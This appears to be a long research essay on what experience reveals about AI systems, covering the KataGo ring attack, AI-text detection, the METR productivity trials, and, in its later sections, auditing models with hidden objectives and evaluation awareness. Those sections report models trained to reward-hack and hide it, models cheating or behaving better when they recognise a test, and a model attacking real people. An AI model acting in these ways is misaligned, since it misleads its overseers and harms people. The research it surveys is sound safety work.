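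Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong program, according to RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, enough to make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

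Playing good Go against KataGo achieves much less. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first to beat it in an official game. He needed nearly five hours and a two-stone head start, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). Shin faced a later version than Pelrine did, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving nine is very large.

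### Who already knew about the flaw

Some people already knew about the weakness, though Wang and colleagues had not heard of it when they trained the adversary. Wu writes in RobertJasiek's thread that the trouble with rings was "first found, in like 2020 or 2021", and that three other programs misjudged the same kind of position. As far as Wang and colleagues know, however, nobody had exploited the weakness before, even though many players used KataGo. In luigi's thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu calls the adversary the first program built to play for such positions. Wang and colleagues' new finding was therefore that an opponent could produce a ring in game after game and win with it.

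People had found more common flaws without any such help. Programs like KataGo were bad at ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. A commenter in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* mentions specialists who could steer the program Leela Zero into one. Ladders come up so often that beginners learn about them early, and players get many chances to see a program get one wrong. KataGo now uses separate code to help with ladders.

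### Why more games would not have helped

Large rings are much rarer. In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand has a ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. A notable case appears in top professional play only every few years. When a ring forms, KataGo may still evaluate it correctly by luck, because many such groups do have enough liberties. A player who suspected a mistake would probably check the position with KataGo, which would give the same wrong answer.

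Suppose a vulnerable ring forms in one game in a thousand. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 games is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so more than a third of players with that much experience would never have seen one. If KataGo loses 97% of the games in which a ring forms, it would lose about ten of 10,000 ordinary games because of this flaw, but about 9,700 of 10,000 against an opponent who can produce a ring every time.

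Another 10,000 ordinary games would give a more precise estimate of how seldom the flaw matters in such games. They would provide almost no information about play against the second opponent, who deliberately causes a distribution shift by changing how often rings occur. Anyone who wants to know how a system behaves in rare conditions, whether it is a Go program or a language model, has to create those conditions.

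KataGo's training had the same limitation. The program had played far more games against itself than any person could play, but so few contained large rings of stones that it never learned to handle them.

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu has a theory about what KataGo learned instead. In each layer of the network, every point on the board receives information only from nearby points, so a count of a group's liberties has to travel from stone to stone. The network may have learned something like this rule:

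count passed on = count received + liberties next to this stone

On a line of stones, the count stops at the end, so adding the counts from each direction gives the right total. A ring has no end, so the count keeps going around. If the ring has six liberties, the count is 6 after one circuit, 12 after two and 18 after three, which makes a group that is nearly captured look very safe. A tiny ring around a single point causes no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Like the water-level rule at Three Mile Island, the shortcut is reliable as long as one condition holds, which it nearly always does.

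Wu tested whether the ring mattered by editing positions. KataGo made big mistakes when Wu added a connection that closed a ring, and stopped making them when Wu broke the ring, even if the stones inside it remained surrounded. These edits are interventions in Woodward's sense and good evidence that the ring causes the error. The evidence for double counting is weaker. Wu is more than 70% confident that the theory is right in outline but accepts that nobody has proved it.

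Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values for positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. The values were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few sets of them in the 26th differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed these same sets. This suggests where to look for the problem, though the researchers note that its root cause may lie elsewhere.

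### Repairs that new attacks defeated

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for about 0.08% of its training games. Wu had spent hours adding examples by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games against the newest network, still by capturing rings.

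Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions in the same way.

| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games won by the ring attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
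| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each repaired version in the table could still lose about half its games or more to a new attack. The repairs helped somewhat, since none of the later attacks won as often as the first. The rows can't be used to measure how quickly the flaw was shrinking, because they involve different adversaries with different amounts of training.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, although the attack was less effective when KataGo searched more.

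They tried two more ambitious repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. The final version of KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended KataGo, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

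In the other, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Ring attacks beat it too, so the neighbour-to-neighbour design cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still be why KataGo goes wrong. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not do better. The other part of his theory, that training games contain too few rings, fits this result well, and Tseng and colleagues also suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness.

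The newest KataGo network that researchers attacked dates from May 2024, and later versions may be better defended. People could still use the attack at about that time. *Adversarial policies in Go* records that Pelrine beat the December 2023 network in March 2024, though KataGo was playing almost without search.

### Chess lessons from inside AlphaZero

Researchers have also studied the inner workings of a game-playing program to learn from its strengths. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took chess ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that, like KataGo, learned by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

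AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then picked positions that illustrated each concept well and used them as puzzles.

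Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

The gains are encouraging, but the study tested only four people, and with so few puzzles a gain of six points is about one more correct answer. The study also compared each grandmaster's scores before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles or from an easier final set.

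The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, much as players always have, without having to read AlphaZero's numbers or learn a definition of a concept. Some of what they learned may well be tacit, and they did not find out how AlphaZero works. Researchers used their study of its mechanism to choose the examples, which someone browsing AlphaZero's games might have taken years to find or might never have noticed.

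### What the players' experience was good for

People also learned the ring attack from examples, in this case the adversary's games. The adversary had found a method that worked, but somebody had to recognise what the winning games had in common, and Pelrine's knowledge of Go presumably made this possible. Skill also helped in carrying out the attack. In the forum thread about it, one player got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost the game. Another eventually won against KataGo at a weak setting.

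Years of familiarity had therefore prepared players to understand the attack once they saw it, but had not led them to discover it. The adversary's deliberate search produced the games that showed it to them. Studying the network's design and internal values has so far partly explained the weakness but has not led to a lasting repair. Wu's theory still helps players who review games with KataGo, because it identifies a kind of position in which a 99% estimate is worth checking. But learning to distrust every large ring would not have warned a player about KataGo's weakness for giving away two stones.

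## What heavy users of language models know about them

Many people now spend more hours with a language model than most Go players ever spent with KataGo. Some of them have become very good at recognising text written by these models. But experienced users can be wrong even about whether a model saves them time.

### Telling machine writing from human writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to fit the same titles and subtitles. Readers said whether a person or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their answer in a paragraph, without being told which answers were right.

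Five people who often used language models for writing or editing read all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong only once. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram, a commercial one, did about as well.

Four other people, who did not use language models for writing, read the first 60 articles. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than chance. They were still fairly confident, averaging 4.0 compared with 4.4 for the five experts. One of the four used language models every day, but for a job in finance and operations. This is only one person, but it suggests that the experts learned from working with the models' prose, not simply from using the models a lot.

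The study shows how good frequent users can be, but it doesn't measure how good they usually are, because its panel was selected for skill. One expert came from the first group of readers. To find more, the researchers recruited ten frequent users with a background in writing or editing and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of that first group. Five passed, and four of those then labelled at least 90% of the first 60 articles correctly and joined the panel.

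Most people seem to be more like the four non-experts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell which articles a language model had written.

Russell and colleagues also tried to disguise the AI articles. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence, but the experts' majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that batch. They then paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook to o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and told it to write articles that would get past a reader who was using the guidebook. The experts were less confident this time, but their majority vote was again right about all 60.

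### Do the experts' reasons explain their accuracy?

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, often pointing to words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including a habit of listing exactly three things. They mentioned quotations in 22%, because the people quoted in AI articles all tended to talk in the same formal way. Each expert had favourite clues, and only one noticed the names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone called Emily or Sarah.

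One expert's mistakes suggest that these reasons were real and not invented afterwards. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. But o1-Pro used both freely, and the expert recognised only 5 of its 30 undisguised articles as AI-written.

The experts may still have relied on something they had not managed to write down. Four of the five recognised at least 26 of the 30 disguised articles, which were supposed to avoid every clue in the guidebook. But o1-Pro did not remove all the old clues, and the experts also spotted new ones, such as a tendency to call people "Dr." or "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

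When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to detect AI articles, it recognised 78% of them overall but only one of the 30 disguised ones. GPT-4o may have applied good advice badly, so this result doesn't prove that the experts left something out. A better test would be to give the guidebook to the four people who had done little better than chance. If they then matched the experts, the experts' knowledge would be almost entirely explicit. William Stanley's team ran a similar test with the simulated sugar factory by giving novices the advice of practised players.

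Even a complete list of clues would describe only what the models write. An expert who knows that a model overuses "testament" can predict that its next article may contain the word without understanding what in the model's training caused the overuse or how to stop it.

### Developers who felt faster

Experience was a much worse guide in a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic models that were among the best available in early 2025.

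Before the study, the developers expected AI to make their tasks 24% shorter. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20% shorter. The trial estimated that AI had made the tasks 19% longer. That estimate is rough because there were so few developers, and the plausible range runs from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times.

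Most of the developers had also used language models for tens to hundreds of hours, though only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had used it were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. Only two developers had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, too few to settle what long experience does. One was faster with AI. The other, who first misreported the figure and later corrected it to over 100 hours, was slower, and including both reduced the apparent benefit of experience to about zero.

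There are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions from the trial. These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the projects were large, with strict standards. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. AI might have saved more time on those tasks. This could help explain the slowdown, but it less easily explains why developers misjudged the tasks they did submit. Some may have confused ease with speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study.

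The tools have also improved. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they wanted to do with AI. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for this with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

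So the developers' belief that AI was helping may have become true. That would not show they had known it all along, since they had believed much the same thing when it was false. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. The survey did not time anyone's work, so we can't tell from it whose estimates were closer.

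People misjudge how much time AI saves on much smaller jobs too. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or editing a sentence. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds on average, but it saved about 8. On the easier half of the tasks, it slowed them down by 10 seconds. They predicted fairly accurately how long they would take on their own.

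In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI. Those who had used AI were then more inclined to think it was faster, and chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. A few minutes of experience had made their judgement worse. This counts against the idea that any experience helps, though it doesn't show what a year of use would do.

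### Predicting where a model will succeed

A user who decides what to give a model has to guess which requests it can handle. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a more capable model can give worse results if it leads people to guess badly. They describe the results a user gets as

performance = Σ h(x) · t(x)

where h(x) is the share of the user's requests that consist of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 if it does not. Standard tests fix the questions in advance. In ordinary use, h depends on what people have come to believe about the model.

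Their example compares two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon realises this and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem and trusts it with arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. If she asks for equal amounts of each, a third of her answers will be wrong, while the first user will get no wrong answers. The second model is better on every measure except how easily people can tell what it is good at.

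To study how people guess what a model can do, Vafa and colleagues showed them a model's answer to one question and asked whether it changed their view of how the model would do on another. In most of the nearly 19,000 responses, people saw no connection between the two questions and kept their view. They tended to change it more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. The researchers then trained a program to imitate these judgements and used it to evaluate eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable, performed best when a user needed to be only 50% sure of an answer before relying on it. It performed worst when the user needed to be 99% sure, because people too often expected it to be right on questions it got wrong.

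The differences in the 99% case were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. All eight models are now old. People in the survey saw only one answer at a time, so the study shows how newcomers generalise, and heavy users might do better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also found that people generally overestimated models' accuracy.

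It is still hard to guess when more capable models will make mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of getting a correct answer to one request and a confident but wrong answer to a very similar one. Teaching people where to expect mistakes is also hard. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that the models it examined had patterns of failure that people could in principle learn, but reports that an earlier attempt to teach such patterns did not make people more accurate when they worked with a language model.

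The most direct comparison of longer-standing and newer users comes from Anthropic (2026), a company with an obvious interest in the answer. It sampled a million conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up for its model Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 points after also adjusting for country, choice of model and type of use.

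This is some evidence that people get better at using a model, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have left. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the measure could favour people whose requests are clear to Claude. Time since sign-up is also a poor measure of practice, because someone who signed up a year ago may have used Claude only twice. Even if practice explains the whole gap, people could have learned to get good answers without learning to recognise bad ones.

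### Getting to know a model by talking to it

Some people explore models through long, open-ended conversations, sometimes over months. They may say that a model has a stable character, with themes it keeps returning to and questions it avoids. They could well notice things that short, standard tests miss, since a model may behave differently two hours into a conversation than in its first reply.

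Heavy users can misread a language model because it bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If a user suspects that a model is secretly melancholy and keeps asking about loneliness, she may be partly causing its replies to grow gloomier. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes another risk. Research on how people forgive machines suggests that users who treat a system as a social being capable of "missteps" excuse its errors, and so keep their view of it when the evidence should have changed it.

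Part of what these users claim is easy to test. A heavy user could write down how the model will respond to 20 new opening messages, and somebody else could send the messages in fresh conversations. If the predictions were clearly better than those of a person who had used the model for a week, that would show the heavy user had learned something about its behaviour. Accurate predictions would not establish what, if anything, the model feels or wants, because many different inner workings could produce the same replies.

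### When the model changes

A company can replace a model overnight, and what people learned about the old one may not apply to the new one. Early in 2025, for example, users began to complain that ChatGPT had become too obsequious, according to Interaksyon's *Too many em dashes?*.

The experts give a more precise picture because they read AI articles from three different models. The table shows how many of the 60 articles in each batch they labelled correctly, calculated from the percentages Russell and colleagues report.

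| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| 2 | 59 | 45 | 53 | 54 | 53 |
| 3 | 54 | 60 | 58 | 35 | 29 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Majority vote | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | 60 |

Expert 2 had the best score on GPT-4o and the worst on Claude. This person had never used Claude and relied more than the others on telltale words, which differ between models. Experts 1, 3 and 4 had not used Claude either, but did well on its articles. Expert 3 trusted slang and contractions, and did slightly worse than chance. Expert 4 paid more attention to how an article flowed and how specific its details were, and got every o1-Pro article right.

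Only some familiarity therefore carries over to a new model. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, Expert 4's generalisations were deeper than Expert 2's. But Expert 2 scored higher on the GPT-4o batch, so an employer who chose between them by those scores would have picked the wrong person for the next model.

Experience with older models can also make people too pessimistic about newer ones. The developer who wrote about the METR trial says that later models needed much less guidance than earlier ones. Someone who learned in 2024 that a model could not do long calculations may still do them by hand, and so never see that newer models get them right.

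### Which judgements users can check

Kahneman and Klein hold that reliable intuition requires good feedback, and this explains much of the difference between the editors and the developers. The editors got no feedback during the study, but they had probably had plenty before it. A person who asks a model for a draft and then edits it knows that a model wrote the text. After a few hundred drafts, she has closely read many examples whose source she knew.

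A developer normally does a task only once, either with AI or without it. Each developer in the METR trial did about 15 different tasks, roughly half of them with AI. A developer who finished a task with AI in two hours couldn't tell whether it would have taken three hours or 90 minutes without it. METR could estimate the difference only by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the average times.

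Users get quick feedback on how to word a request, because they can see whether the next answer is better. They get much less feedback on whether an answer is true. Suppose a model cites 500 sources over a year and invents 10 of them, and its user looks up 25 at random. She has about a 60% chance of finding no invented sources. If she finds none, she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model doesn't make sources up.

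Studies of people learning to use AI fit this explanation. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), demonstrations and extra time helped data science students write clearer requests, but the students still found it hard to judge the results. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) followed people as they learned what kinds of mistakes a translation system makes. Fluent and intermediate speakers of the language steadily improved, while those with only basic skills struggled. The better speakers could presumably catch some errors themselves. Showing people a transcript of the original speech helped them understand the system accurately, but highlighting the system's likely errors led them to rely on it too much.

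Feedback corrects people's beliefs only if they record it and compare it with what they expected. The people in Yu and colleagues' experiment had just spent time typing requests and reading replies, and could have noticed how long it took, but they came away more convinced that AI was fast. Perhaps time seems to pass more quickly when a task takes less effort, or perhaps they didn't look at the clock.

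An office could fairly easily measure how AI affects the time its routine tasks take by tossing a coin for a month to decide which tasks get AI and recording how long each one takes. A similar check is much harder to arrange for the judgements that oversight staff make. If a reviewer approves a harmful output and nobody traces the harm back to that output, the reviewer will remember the approval as a correct decision.

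## Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Useful feedback is even harder to get when a model hides what it is doing. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and search its training data discovered its hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

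Later experiments seem to weaken this apparently strong evidence that talking to a model is no substitute for examining its internals. In one experiment with 56 models, the most successful automated auditors had no access to internals and relied on many varied prompts.

### How the researchers planted the aim

Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. If the reward model has a flaw, such as giving extra marks for long answers, the language model can earn high scores by padding, even though its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

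In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have reward hacking as its objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Finally, they tried to get it to reveal this objective and trained it not to. Among other habits, the model recommended bottled water too often.

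The model also exploited flaws that appeared in the documents but not in the later training, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of habits. A user who noticed the bottled water would have found one quirk. Someone who knew the aim and the list of flaws could predict habits she had never seen, so her explanation would be deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense.

### Internals or training data?

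The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which a person can recognise as standing for a topic such as flattery or computer code. They also searched the training data and tried unusual kinds of prompt. For example, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things that training has removed from its replies.

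The comparison between teams cannot show which kind of access mattered, because the three successful teams had both the internals and the training data, and either might have been enough. The sample of four teams is also very small. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without this access.

The training data was unusually useful to search in this experiment because the researchers had taught the model about the flaws through documents, which a team could find by searching for the right words. If a company's model picked up a bad aim by accident, the training data might contain nothing so explicit.

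Knowing what a model was trained on is also different from knowing its mechanism. An auditor could learn from the training data why a model came to recommend bottled water and still not know how its internal numbers produce the recommendation. But usually only the developer has the training data, so a hospital that wanted to use the model could not search it.

### Automated auditors

People who have learned the answer cannot play the game again, which makes it hard to compare tools fairly. So in July 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to AI auditors, which can start fresh each time. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an auditor that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early guess. When the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled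 their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. But the researchers had used the same game while developing the auditors, so the auditors' win rates may not hold for other hidden objectives.

Another of Anthropic's auditors holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, although a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts. We can't compare this result with the 42%, because a behaviour is probably easier to find than the aim behind it. A few conversations may be enough to show that a model flatters people, but not why it does.

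### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They gave versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained every model not to confess, using a milder method on half of each group and a stronger one on the rest.

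The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right, even if the auditor couldn't tell which one.

Three of the tools changed how the auditor could prompt the model:

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format.
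- In user sampling, it writes the user's message.
- In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model carries on from there.

These tools helped a great deal when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and the auditor read the results, but they did not help when the auditor had to think of its own prompts.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Access to internals | Success rate |
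|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Five internal tools, on average | Yes | About 35% |
| Honesty steering, one of those five | Yes | 22.3% |

The average for the internal tools combines the results for the four groups of models. One tool, honesty steering, lowers that average. It adds a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false reports. The other four internal tools averaged between 38% and 39%, slightly better than conversation alone and well below the best prompting tools.

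So questioning a model can work better than examining its internals, at least for an auditor like this one. But an ordinary chat window doesn't offer text completion or user sampling, and few users would try hundreds of very different prompts. The experiment supports systematic searching, the kind that exposed KataGo's weakness, more than long acquaintance.

The prompting tools' advantage also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, perhaps because such models readily produce similar documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. Nobody knows which group real models with hidden aims would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025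 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify those that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. Ordinary conversation exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to regulation and criticism of government, the auditor succeeded in eight. Prefilling and text completion with varied prompts each succeeded in 15.

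In another case, the auditor had good internal evidence but couldn't use it. The model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. It made a similar mistake with evidence from conversations. It read summaries of a model growing steadily more excitable and concluded that the model was a flatterer. In both cases it had accurate information about the model but didn't understand why the model behaved as it did. A more capable auditor, or an experienced person, might have made the connection.

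### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. A language model might recognise a test because its replies depend on everything in the text it receives, and a test often contains clues, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, report that models could tell tests from real use when asked (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

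A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and b its rate when it does not. Then

rate seen in testing = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose the model recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 8% of the time otherwise. A thousand tests would reveal about four cases of misbehaviour, while a thousand real uses would produce about 80 if the model mistook none of them for tests. As with KataGo, more tests of the same kind would not correct the underestimate.

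Something like this seems to have happened before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell unexpectedly to zero, and that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model was running, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. That figure is rough, because the change only partly removed the recognition and might have affected the model in other ways. But someone who judged the model only by its ordinary test results would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

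A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a single sentence in the instructions can have a similar effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

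In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a more complicated pattern. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and naming the right purpose had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. This may explain why peralice's sentence affected Fable 5.2 so much, since it mentioned what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that there was one.

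Evaluation awareness can also accompany bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results.

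This reasoning may have led the model to attack, or it may have been an excuse for an attack that was already likely. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that the situation is not real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

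An overseer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adjusting every model's test results in the same way. Sonnet 4.5 looked better in tests than it was, OpenAI's models looked worse, and the effect may depend on what a model takes the test to be about.

One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the replies. The new model should then have fewer clues that it is being tested. This method would probably be less useful for finding rare kinds of misbehaviour, because few ordinary conversations give a model the opportunity to misbehave in those ways.

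Another approach is to see what happens after release. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

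So even professional evaluators drew on something like familiarity. They had a good reason, since most real use contains no test for a model to recognise. But a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about behaviour that requires an unusual opportunity, and most of the users who supplied this evidence were not looking for sabotage.

### How far interpretability reaches

If behaviour in tests can mislead, it would help to know what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. A complete explanation would have given people objectual understanding of a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because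 a complete account had proved difficult. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one method, which does not need people to supply examples of correct translations. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. A fluent description of a model's internal activity can also be wrong, and it is harder to check than a description of the model's behaviour.

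Partial knowledge of a mechanism can be useful. The researchers who worked on Sonnet 4.5 needed to find only one pattern, related to one question, rather than explain the whole model. They could test whether the pattern mattered by removing it and watching what the model did.

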